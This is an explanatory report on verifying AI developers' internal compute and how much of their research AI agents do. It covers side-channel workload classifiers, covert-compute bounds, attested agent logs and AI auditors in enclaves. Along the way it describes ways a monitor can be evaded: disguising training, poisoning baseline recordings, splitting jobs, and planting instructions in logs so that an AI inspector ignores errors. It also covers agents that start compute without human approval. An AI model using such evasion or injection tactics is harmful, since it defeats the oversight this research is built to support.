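Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, placed a Rogowski coil around the supply cable of an Nvidia H200 accelerator and made 930 five-second recordings. The coil is a loop that picks up changes in the cable's current through their magnetic field. The recordings covered 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during training and inference, and 25 other states, such as an idle chip and programs unrelated to AI. When tested on models that weren't in its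 training data, a classifier correctly sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work 97 percent of the time.

The chip's own sensors can also reveal training, but the developer controls the software that reads them and could replay old readings. To evade a separate coil, the developer has to change the computation itself. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 percent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after showing it examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule based on the drop in power during the update raised this to at least 98 percent. They added the rule for that particular disguise, so the result is weak evidence about untested disguises.

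*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a check that needs no examples of cheating. The developer declares what a chip is allowed to do, which in this study is running a model or standing idle, and the verifier records the chip's supply current while it does so. A statistical model learns the patterns in these recordings and flags anything else.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The system flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson also ran it as a continuous monitor, with training hidden among periods of declared inference. It detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of purely declared work.

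These impressive figures come from less than a day of recordings and cover only five disguises. A real developer could study the monitor and invent others. Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on a single H200, and they say the method still has to be tested on other kinds of chip. Both studies measured the current of individual chips, not of a cluster in which thousands of chips wait for each other.

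One false alarm is not enough to estimate the rate reliably. If the rate were one per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The verifier could ignore alarms unless many chips triggered them at the same time, since a large training run uses many chips. Someone would have to test how much small-scale training this would let the developer hide.

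The monitor's weakest point is the recording of permitted work that sets what counts as normal. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97 percent of idle time, so the mistake was easy to notice. But if the developer secretly trains a model during the recording, training will count as normal too. The monitor can then miss hidden training later, and no alarms during declared work would reveal the problem. The verifier therefore needs independent evidence of what the chip was doing during the recording, which it could perhaps get by supplying the workload or replaying it afterwards.

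For internal compute, the method also works only if training is forbidden. In an ordinary research cluster, training is part of the declared work, and the verifier can't tell from the current whether a particular run is the one the developer declared. The method is better suited to a pause, or to a cluster that the developer says it uses only to serve customers. It would still be difficult to apply to reinforcement learning, because the chips that generate a model's attempts are doing inference. The verifier would also have to monitor the chips that update the weights, wherever they were.

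### Measuring the amount of computation from power

Compute accounting requires knowing how much work the chips did. A power meter measures this only imperfectly, because the energy needed for one operation depends on the numbers being multiplied, the number format, where the data is stored and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much computation a developer could hide even from a perfect meter.

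The verifier has to accept any reading that honest work could have produced. A developer can therefore do the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy it saves on something else. The largest hidden workload, as a share β of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format, is the smaller of two limits:

β = min { h(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r꜀ + e, γ(1 − h) }

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. A declared operation uses at most r₁ and at least r₀ of energy, and a hidden one uses at least r꜀. The term e covers uncertainty about factors such as cooling and idle power. The second limit applies because hidden work must fit into the time left over. The factor γ is how many times faster the chip runs in the number format of the hidden work.

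Suppose the declared work takes up half the machine's capacity and uses between 1.0 and 1.4 units of energy per operation, while a hidden operation uses 0.8. If e is zero, the first limit is 0.5 × 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. If the chip runs twice as fast in the hidden work's format, the second limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The first limit is lower, so the developer could hide up to a quarter of the machine's capacity.

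On Nvidia A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues found a worst case of β = 1.16. β can exceed 1 because hidden work can use a faster number format. The worst case combines the conditions most favourable to the cheat, which may not all be possible at once. But a schedule designed to match the energy use of honest work still reached a β of at least 0.41. A power meter alone therefore provides weak evidence of how much computation took place.

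The meter is much more useful when the verifier has other evidence. If the verifier can replay the declared work under known conditions and restrict the developer in other ways, β falls as low as 0.059. The 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month at its peak. If its chips behave like A100s, the developer could still hide about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. That is half of what it could hide by exploiting the missing hours and the uncertain utilisation, but about five times the computation used to train GPT-3.

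Kimpson and colleagues assume that the declared work took place, which a power meter can't confirm. They calculate β using only the total energy and how many operations it could have powered. Their results therefore don't contradict the two studies of electric current, in which researchers tried to recognise the kind of work from rapid changes over a few seconds.

### Filling the memory

A verifier can also test what a machine's memory contains. It fills the memory with random data, which the machine can't compress, and then gives the machine a strict time limit to return randomly chosen pieces. If the machine always returns them in time, its memory has little room left for a hidden model or program.

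The time limit is meant to stop the machine from keeping the random data somewhere else. According to figures Cankaya collects, reading from a server's own memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond, fetching from another server takes one or two microseconds, and reading from a very fast disk takes three or more. He knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's by timing. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours, so the verifier could do this only occasionally.

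At the start of a pause, such a test could show that a cluster no longer held a certain model, but the developer could still have a copy elsewhere.

### Costs and guards

Cankaya expects companies and governments to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1 percent. Sensors are cheap by that standard. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a funding proposal for a small test rig, lists a Rogowski coil at $150 and a thermal camera at $400. One coil for each accelerator would add 0.5 percent to the price of a $30,000 H100. The recording equipment needn't be specialized, because Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with only one measurement in 256, or about 39,000 a second, which is similar to the rate used for music. Installation and guards could easily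 cost more than the sensors.

| | Attestation by commercial chips | Network taps and evaluation environment | Current sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use with existing machines | Only chips that have the feature | Intended for any AI hardware, using parts already on sale | Any chip with a supply cable that the sensor fits around |
| Known cost | Training 1 to 4 percent slower on single H100s | No measured cost; the target is below 10 percent of the hardware's price | About $150 per coil, plus recorders, installation and staff |
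| What the verifier must protect | The chip and its signing key | The taps, every other way out of the pod and the evaluation environment | The sensor, its cable and the recorder |
| State of testing | On sale, but unproven for large training runs | Separate parts only | Two studies of individual chips, not of clusters |

The main advantage of outside instruments over attestation is that the verifier can choose, build and replace them. The verifier doesn't have to wait years for sealed AI chips or trust the chip maker's certificates, although Cankaya's system still needs several new parts.

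This independence requires more physical security. Attestation works without an inspector in the building, as long as the verifier trusts the chip to protect its key. But a coil moved to a different cable will accurately measure the wrong chip. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Cankaya's design also needs guards around the data centre and sensors for suspicious radio signals and sounds.

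The evaluation environment needs the strictest protection because it contains both the developer's secrets and computers that the verifier controls. According to Cankaya, even a few leaked bits could matter there. But the environment might fill only three server racks, which would make it far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

A domestic regulator could start with less. During a pause, it could put current sensors on the accelerators the developer says it isn't using for training and send inspectors to check them without warning. This would be cheap, and it would reveal nothing about the weights or code beyond what can be inferred from the current. But a sensor measures only the chip it is attached to, so the regulator would still need the register of chips, the invoices and the searches for hidden sites to know whether it had found all the machines.

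## Can a developer prove how much of its research was done by AI?

Sensors on a cluster's power cables can reveal that a chip is training a model, but not whether a researcher or an AI agent decided to train it. This matters to people who worry that AI systems will soon build their own successors. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. The two companies count different things, so a verifier has to work out what each figure measures before asking for proof.

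### What the published figures count

Anthropic's figure comes from a prototype it calls the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

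Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February and 26 percent in August. By August, more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Even when Claude leads, a person still gives the instruction and supervises the work.

The percentage of research done by AI depends on how the rater counts the work. Suppose a company completes 100 research tasks. AI leads 26 that would each take a person two hours, and people lead the other 74, which take ten hours each. AI has led 26 percent of the tasks, but those tasks account for less than 7 percent of the hours.

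Anthropic also used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. The rise since February is some reassurance, because if the rater often labelled collaboration as leadership, the February figure should have been higher too, unless there was little collaboration to mislabel then.

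OpenAI's main figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so one agent running around the clock adds three agent-workdays a day. The research organisation could therefore nearly reach 3.1 by giving each researcher one agent that never stopped. The figure would also rise if the agents took longer over the same tasks. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets it as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

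OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Very little of the text was high-level planning. That fits the company's statement that people still set its research priorities, but the amount of text is a poor measure of influence on research. The code for a minor experiment may run to thousands of lines, even though a decision to start a training run that occupies half a cluster may fit in one sentence.

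OpenAI's claim to have an "automated research intern" is about the system's ability, so it doesn't establish what share of the company's research the system does. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often its agents succeeded and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half needed at least one human intervention.

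### Measuring the results instead

METR assessed Anthropic by how fast its models were improving, rather than by counting tasks. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, a NewsBreak news story, that METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and could confidently rule out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. But the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.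 Signed logs would not have removed that uncertainty, because METR's problem was interpreting the data.

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's earlier risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the number of respondents, the coarseness of the questions and how Anthropic had framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

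OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes perplexity as a measure that a developer could prove more easily. It reflects how well a model predicts the next token in unseen text, and a lower score is better. A developer could commit to a model's weights and prove the score with an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof. The verifier could supply text written after the commitment, so the developer could not have trained the model on it.

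However, perplexity reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between companies. thezvi raises both objections in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. A better score also doesn't show whether the improvement came from AI research agents, human ideas or more chips.

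### Why evidence from the chips isn't enough

Chips do the same kind of arithmetic whether an AI agent asks a model to design an experiment or a customer asks it to fix a website, so a sensor on the power cable would record much the same current in both cases.

Even a perfect version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, which distinguishes training from inference, would label both requests as inference. It would also label a training run as training whether an agent or a researcher started it.

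Such a classifier could still put an upper bound on the computation used to run the agents themselves. In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, AI agents and other model outputs took 1.44 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. If sensors confirmed that inference took 20 percent of the time, running the agents could not have taken more than that. But this bound doesn't cover the computation that agents start, since an agent can spend a few minutes writing a request for a training run that lasts a week.

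To find out who started the work, the verifier needs the developer's logs.

### Recording what an agent did

The attestation company OPAQUE designed TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) to make logs of AI agents harder to falsify. Each record links the software an agent ran, the machine environment, the policies that applied, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. Hardware signs the record, and the developer can enter it in a ledger that makes later changes detectable. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the Linux Foundation will govern the specification and that AMD, Intel and Microsoft support it. Developers downloaded TRACE's software library almost 135,000 times in ten weeks, which suggests interest but doesn't show how many companies rely on the records.

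For internal compute, the most useful part of TRACE would be its record of tools. To run an experiment, an agent has to call the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. A TRACE record could link that call to the agent's software and to a policy, such as one requiring human approval for every job above 100 chip-hours. But the record would be just as valid if the policy let agents start any job they liked. OPAQUE's chief executive therefore goes too far, at least for claims about research, in saying that with TRACE people can "prove what [AI agents] actually did".

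The record also has to identify the model behind the agent. An agent is usually an ordinary program that sends text to a model and acts on the reply. The model may run on a different machine, so attesting to the program doesn't identify the model. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for AI agents, describes a method called SVIP for showing that a particular model produced a particular output. A developer could also use the replay methods or zero-knowledge proofs described earlier.

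### Letting an AI inspector read the logs

A month of agent logs is far too long for a person to read, and it contains the research methods the developer wants to hide. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes that an AI auditor read such material inside an enclave and give the verifier only very short answers. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The auditor starts in the enclave and attests to its software, which both sides have been able to inspect.
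2. The developer hashes every file it offers for inspection and signs the list of hashes. If a file changes later, the audit stops.
3. The verifier's own AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones.
4. For each narrow question, the auditor lists, searches and reads files through a program that the developer runs. The developer limits the number of requests, for example to 50 per question.
5. The auditor answers true, false, unsure or error. A fixed filter blocks any other reply, and the verifier gets no explanation.
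6. The developer and the auditor both sign the record of the exchange. The auditor encrypts its reasoning so that only the developer can open it, perhaps to defend itself in court.

The signed record is a chain of hashes:

Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ∥ qᵢ ∥ aᵢ)

Here qᵢ is a request from the auditor, aᵢ is the developer's reply, and ∥ joins pieces of data end to end. Each hash includes the one before it, so changing an old reply would change every later hash.

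The short answers limit how much the verifier can learn. A choice among four answers carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits, too few for a 256-bit encryption key, let alone a model's weights. But a rival might need only one question to find out whether a developer had tried a certain training method. A developer would therefore want to approve the questions beforehand, which Rowstron suggests as a possible extension.

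Rowstron tested the system on 21 published computer science papers and their code. The verifier's agent had to answer two questions about whether the code matched the paper and three about the code itself: whether it was complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Rowstron then repeated the test with each codebase paired with the wrong paper.

All 42 answers about the match were correctly negative with the wrong papers, and 37 of another 42 were positive with the right papers. Rowstron inspected the other five and found them reasonable. The longest of these audits took 85 minutes. Seven of the 21 took more than 40 questions in total, so they would have needed a larger limit or more than one session.

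The other three questions concerned only the code, so changing the paper should not have changed the answers. But 18 of the 63 answers (29 percent) changed. Rowstron reports less than 20 percent, which is correct only if the total includes the questions about the match. Measures such as Anthropic's index may be unreliable in the same way, because asking "Did AI lead this task?" is more like asking whether code is good than asking whether it matches a description.

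As another check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, full access to the same material. Its results differed from the auditing system's on 11 answers, all to the three questions about the code alone. In one case, the auditing system had rated a codebase as complete, but the coding tool found that the source files were empty skeletons. Both systems used the same Gemini model, so they may have missed some of the same mistakes.

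Rowstron's test imitated an enclave on an ordinary processor and sent the material to Gemini over the internet, because smaller models that could run inside a real enclave were less capable. An AI developer is very unlikely to send its research logs to a competitor. It could run its own model in the enclave instead, but the verifier would then have to rely on a model that the developer had trained.

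Adding inspectors helps less if they come from the same family of models. Suppose each inspector misses 10 percent of violations. If their mistakes were independent, two inspectors would both miss only 1 percent. But if half of each inspector's misses come from a weakness they share, at least 5 percent will escape however many inspectors there are. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes this limit and proposes grading auditors on their independence, including the models and tools they use. Under its protocol, a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion must sign it, and auditors that report how many faults they catch must also report their false alarms.

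A dishonest developer could also hide instructions to the inspector in the logs, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Rowstron can't prevent this without stopping the inspector from reading the files properly. Instead, the design preserves the instructions in a record that the developer has signed, so a later investigation could find them. Agents also write much of the text in logs of internal research, and they could influence the inspector without any employee knowing.

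### Working through one claim

The logs can support a precise claim better than a general one. Suppose a developer says that agents started at most 20 percent of its research compute last month without human approval. Before anyone can prove this, both sides have to agree on several definitions:

- **Research compute** is the chip-hours on the developer's clusters, except those that served customers.
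- An agent **started** a job if its key signed the request to the scheduler.
- **Approval** is a statement that a named employee signed before the job began, and it includes a hash of the job's description.

The scheduler would run in an enclave and refuse requests without a valid signature. Employees would keep their keys on small devices that work only when someone touches them, because otherwise an agent running on a researcher's computer might sign as the researcher. For each job, the scheduler would record who requested it, any approval and the chip-hours used.

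Assume the 10,000-chip cluster did only research that month. The logs might then show the following:

| Workload | Chip-hours | Started by agents without approval |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 4,320,000 | 0 |
| AI agents and other model outputs | 1,440,000 | 360,000 |
| Small experiments | 1,080,000 | 540,000 |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** | **1,260,000** |

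The verifier counts all the unexplained time against the developer. The agents' share is still 17.5 percent, so the claim holds for this cluster. An attested program could add up the secret log and release only the answer "yes".

The claim would be false if more than 180,000 further chip-hours lacked a genuine approval. The verifier can check the large run's approval directly, which leaves 1.62 million approved chip-hours to test. If 180,000 of these, or 11 percent, had false approvals, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one by picking 26 chip-hours at random and examining the job behind each. Larger jobs are more likely to be picked, which is appropriate because they contribute more to the total.

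With secure hardware, the verifier could establish which model the agent used, how many chip-hours each job took, that nobody had altered the log and that an employee's key had signed the approval. It would still need compute accounting to show that no jobs ran outside the log.

### What an approval doesn't show

A valid signature doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. If the small experiments averaged 90 chip-hours, there would be 12,000 of them a month. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 1,000 hours a month, about six people's full working time. A company in a hurry might give the task to one person who approves everything.

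The news site The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. Even at five seconds each, checking a billion decisions a month would take almost 9,000 people working full time, so human approval at that scale has to cover large jobs or general permissions rather than individual actions.

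Signing times can expose the most careless approvals. Someone who approves 200 experiments in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each and can't be examining them carefully. A slow approval is weaker evidence of careful review, since the person may have been doing something else. The verifier could learn more by interviewing approvers, or by inserting a few proposals with serious mistakes and counting how many they reject. Those tests would show how well approvers generally do their job, but not whether someone understood a particular experiment.

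The origin of an idea is even harder to establish. An accurate scheduler log records who submitted a job, who may not be the one who thought of it. A researcher might ask an agent for ten suggestions, choose one and submit the job under their own name, or spend a week working out an experiment and leave an agent to submit it. Reading researchers' conversations with agents would help if they were recorded, but people also get ideas from meetings and from reports that AI wrote weeks earlier.

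An AI inspector could rate the conversations on Epoch AI's scale and release only the overall percentage. This would let an outsider check Anthropic's rating without reading its Slack messages. A signature on the result would prove that the agreed inspector had rated the agreed records. People would still have to test the accuracy of the ratings by rating a sample themselves and comparing the results. They would also have to check that the records gave a fair picture of the work, because a researcher who gets an idea from an agent may not mention it on Slack.

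### Rules about things that are easier to count

A regulator could avoid some of these arguments by writing rules about things it can count. It might require a signed approval for every job above 1,000 chip-hours, or limit how many agents may run at once. The developer could then prove compliance without anyone deciding whether people or AI had led the research.

The developer could also reorganise its work to satisfy the rule without changing much in practice. In the worked example, one employee could sign a single permission for agents to run any experiments they liked that month. The 540,000 chip-hours of small experiments would then count as approved, and the share started without approval would fall from 17.5 to 10 percent, even though the agents would have as much freedom as before.

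Other rules have similar weaknesses. If a rule requires approval for jobs above 1,000 chip-hours, an agent can split a large experiment into jobs of 900. A limit on the number of agents encourages the developer to give each one more work. Moving agents to faster chips reduces their running time even if they do the same work. A company could also set up a subsidiary whose agents do research as paying customers, so that their work no longer counts as internal. After OpenAI restricted Astra, other models took up most of the freed capacity within a week, which shows how quickly a developer can redirect its chips.

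The regulator can close some of these gaps by adding up all the jobs that come from one request and by requiring each approval to name a maximum number of chip-hours. It can also track several measures, because a trick that improves one may worsen another. For example, splitting jobs increases their number. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics in four categories, including tests of how models behave in controlled environments. The regulator could also use company accounts to measure the share of research spending that goes to machines instead of salaries, though that share would also rise if chips became more expensive.

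A limit would also change the developer's incentives. Anthropic published its 26 percent figure when no rule capped it and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had little reason to understate Claude's contribution. If the law set a maximum of 30 percent, Anthropic would have a reason to rate borderline tasks as collaboration. Past figures are therefore a poor guide to how well the index would work as a legal limit.

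Requiring people to approve the largest jobs looks like the most promising of these rules. In the example, one training run used 60 percent of the cluster's computing time for the month. A regulator could require several named people to sign off on a run of that size, ask them afterwards why they approved it, and compare their reasons with the committed description. Thousands of small experiments would still go without close human review, and the most important discovery might come from one of them.

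## How would a regulator use these proofs, and what would they still disclose?

To check a rule that several people must approve every large training run, the regulator has to know that each run exists. A run's size and dates may be among the developer's most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive for the company to share publicly. A proof can hide the weights, data and code, but the regulator has to learn something from it, and a rival might be able to use the same information.

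### What a working proof discloses

In the earlier example of a 10,000-chip cluster, one large training run occupied 6,000 chips. If the developer reported how many chip-hours it used for training and experiments each day, the daily total would fall from 180,000 to 36,000 when that run ended. A rival that saw the reports could guess that a new model was nearly ready and launch its own model sooner.

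Labels reveal the developer's priorities. A year of reports divided into training, experiments and customer service would show whether the company was moving chips from products to research, and a new robotics label would reveal a new project. Broader labels hide more, but a regulator that sees only "research" can't tell safety tests from training, the distinction that mattered in OpenAI's account of its pause.

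Some proofs also reveal a model's size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If a proof shows that one training step took 6 × 10¹⁹ operations on 10 million tokens, the model used about a trillion parameters for each token. The length of a file of weights also reveals the model's size, even if the file is encrypted. At two bytes per parameter, a one-terabyte file contains about 500 billion parameters. The developer can hide the file's true length by padding it with random data, which requires only extra storage.

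Developers care about keeping model architectures secret. Anthropic keeps its own off limits even to the METR staff who work in its offices, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Most current zero-knowledge systems reveal the architecture to the verifier, so they would disclose information that Anthropic withholds from METR.

The usual way to avoid disclosing a figure is to prove that it is below a threshold. This works only if the verifier can't keep changing the threshold. Suppose a run used between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. A verifier that could ask about as many thresholds as it liked, halving the range each time on a logarithmic scale, would know the total to within about 4 percent after seven questions. Asking about the same threshold every day would also reveal the day the run crossed it. A fixed threshold and a single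 answer at the end of the run avoid both problems, but then the verifier can't see a developer approaching the limit.

A developer could protect its launch dates by reporting each quarter's work three months after the quarter ended, when the timing would be worth much less to a rival. But the regulator would then learn about work from the start of the quarter six months after it happened. In the earlier example, a developer that exploited every gap in its accounts could finish a secret run of 10²⁵ operations in just over three months. Daily commitments would stop the developer from rewriting its records during the delay, but the regulator would still find out too late to stop the run.

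Several developers could also pool their reports, so that outsiders saw only the combined total. With two companies in the pool, each could subtract its own figure and learn the other's. Larger pools hide more, but if a company leaves, the change in the total can reveal its figure. A regulator also can't tell from a pooled figure which company broke a rule, so pooling suits public statistics better than enforcement.

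### Questions and faults that add up

Limiting the number of questions keeps small disclosures from adding up. In Rowstron's design for an AI inspector, 40 short answers could reveal at most 80 bits. But the verifier may run out of questions just after getting a suspicious answer. The two sides could agree in advance that a failed check gives the verifier a certain number of extra questions.

A dishonest verifier might also extract information through deliberate errors. Suppose its checking program is secretly written to report a malfunction whenever a workload uses a certain training method. The malfunction would look accidental to the developer, but the verifier would learn that the method is in use. With 1,000 checks a month, each ending in either a pass or a malfunction, the verifier could receive up to 1,000 bits a month.

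If checking instead stops for the month after three malfunctions, the verifier could learn at most about 27 bits, because there are about 167 million ways to distribute up to three malfunctions among 1,000 checks. Genuine faults would count towards the limit too. At the average false rejection rate that Su and colleagues measured for replay, 0.055 percent, an honest system would have about one every two months. At their worst rate, 1.1 percent, it would reach the limit in about eight days. The limit is therefore practical only with well-tested equipment, and someone has to investigate each time it stops the checks.

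### Who runs the checks

Reading the checking program before it runs would be safer for the developer and the regulator than trying to catch a hidden instruction afterwards. Both could build the program from the same source code and sign it, and the enclave would receive secret data only if both signatures were present. This would prevent the regulator from adding a spying function on its own, or the developer from removing an inconvenient test. Either could still block an urgent security fix by refusing to sign, so an independent laboratory would need the power to settle the dispute after a few days.

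The Institute for Progress, the policy group where Fist and Khan work, wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to lead work on verification with industry, and recommends a CAISI budget of at least $84 million a year. Industry would contribute chips and engineers that the government lacks. Companies would also help design the tests they would have to pass, which is a good reason for someone outside the industry to give the final approval.

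The approved measurements should be in a public log that nobody can edit without leaving a trace. Otherwise, an official could accept a weaker version of the program from a favoured company, or give one company a version that leaks that company's secrets. Publishing the measurements reveals little about the developer, since each one is only a hash.

The regulator and the developer should choose the sample together. A regulator choosing alone could use its choices to learn about projects that interest it, and a developer choosing alone would pick records it knew to be clean. To choose together, each picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it, so that neither can change its number after seeing the other's. Once both hashes have arrived, they reveal the numbers and add them, and the sum determines which records to check.

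The party that reveals its number last is the first to know which records are in the sample. A developer that saw an awkward record there might claim that its computer had crashed, so the rules have to treat a missing number as a failure. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that an agreement could define any refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that the other side could presume the refusal was hiding a real breach, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

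Someone also has to settle disputes about access and redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the nonprofit research lab's voluntary agreement to review OpenAI's safety tests. Under that agreement, disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of management but still part of the organisation under review. A regulator would need a route of appeal to a court or tribunal, with technical experts who could see the secret evidence.

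### Fault or fraud?

The most difficult disputes will be about what a failed check means, because a check can fail even when the developer is honest. Chips produce errors, disks lose files, and rerunning the same computation sometimes gives a different result. Researchers use the term "attribution" for finding out who or what caused a failure.

The number of failures helps a regulator distinguish false records from chance errors. At Su and colleagues' average rate, an honest developer would fail one or two checks in 3,000. A developer that had falsified 1 percent of its records would fail about 30, if the check always recognised a false one, and that many would be hard to attribute to chance. If it had falsified only 0.1 percent, it would fail four or five, but an honest developer would also fail five or more about 3 percent of the time. A regulator that audited ten honest companies every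 month would therefore see five or more failures in about three audits a year.

An investigation agreed in advance might go like this:

1. Both sides preserve the hashes, the replay results and the maintenance records of the chips involved.
2. They replay the workload several times, on the same type of chip and on another type. If the difference disappears, the checking equipment was probably at fault.
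3. If it persists, they give the original chip a calculation with a known answer. A damaged chip may get this wrong too, though some faults come and go.
4. They check more work from the same chip, run and week. Hardware faults should affect unimportant jobs as well as important ones, whereas fraud should be concentrated where the developer benefits.
5. If they can't find the cause by a fixed deadline, the regulator counts the chip-hours as unexplained, without accusing anyone of fraud.

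The last step gives developers much less reason to invent faults, because they can no longer use a fault to excuse missing hours. It also leaves an honest developer with unreliable machines a smaller margin for error under any limit on compute. That seems fair, since the developer is best placed to repair the machines.

None of this shows what anyone intended. A false record might come from an engineer's mistake or an order from the chief executive. Baker and colleagues include staff interviews and whistleblower programmes among their six layers of verification, and consider both fairly simple to set up. They don't know how well either would work, because that depends on how many people were involved and how loyal or convincing they were. Better lie detectors might make interviews more useful, but Baker and colleagues warn that governments could abuse them.

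### What the law requires now

The EU AI Act gives a regulator some of the powers it would need. Companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU must document the computation used in training and provide the documentation on request. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can demand more information, evaluate a model, appoint independent experts and ask for access through "appropriate technical means", including source code. It can fine a company for refusing or giving misleading answers.

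That wording seems broad enough to include a test in an enclave, but the Act doesn't require a developer's chips to sign reports. Its duties mainly apply to models that companies place on the market. It generally excludes research and development before that point, so an experimental model that stays inside the company may never be covered.

California's SB 53 comes closer to covering internal compute. It requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. Both laws rely on companies' own reports, backed by penalties, and neither requires attestation from chips.

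Technical evidence would fit more naturally into the audits in Illinois's SB 315. An auditor checking whether a company had followed its own procedures could accept signed records from the company's chips, much as a financial auditor accepts a statement from a bank. The auditor would still have to find out whether the records were complete.

Two bills in Congress also deal with internal use, according to Fist and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether internal use was involved. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on certain unreleased models, including any that had shown, without prompting, that they could automate or greatly speed up AI research.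 A developer could in principle attach an attestation to any of these reports.

The Chip Security Act would require exported advanced chips to have location tracking. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, a House committee approved it in 2026 and the Senate's annual defence bill includes a version of it. The bill is about smuggling and wouldn't cover chips that stay in the United States. A chip's location also doesn't show what it computes. The briefing also advises data centre operators to know who owns the chips they host, who uses them and for what purpose, because the operators may be liable under export law. A regulator could compare operators' records of this with a developer's declarations.

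In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its new outside assessments as part of what it had pledged under the accord. The same week, California sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Lawsuits can force companies to produce records they would not otherwise publish, and those logs would be much harder to dispute in court if they came with dated commitments.

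### An evaluator inside the company

Until 2026, outside testers usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

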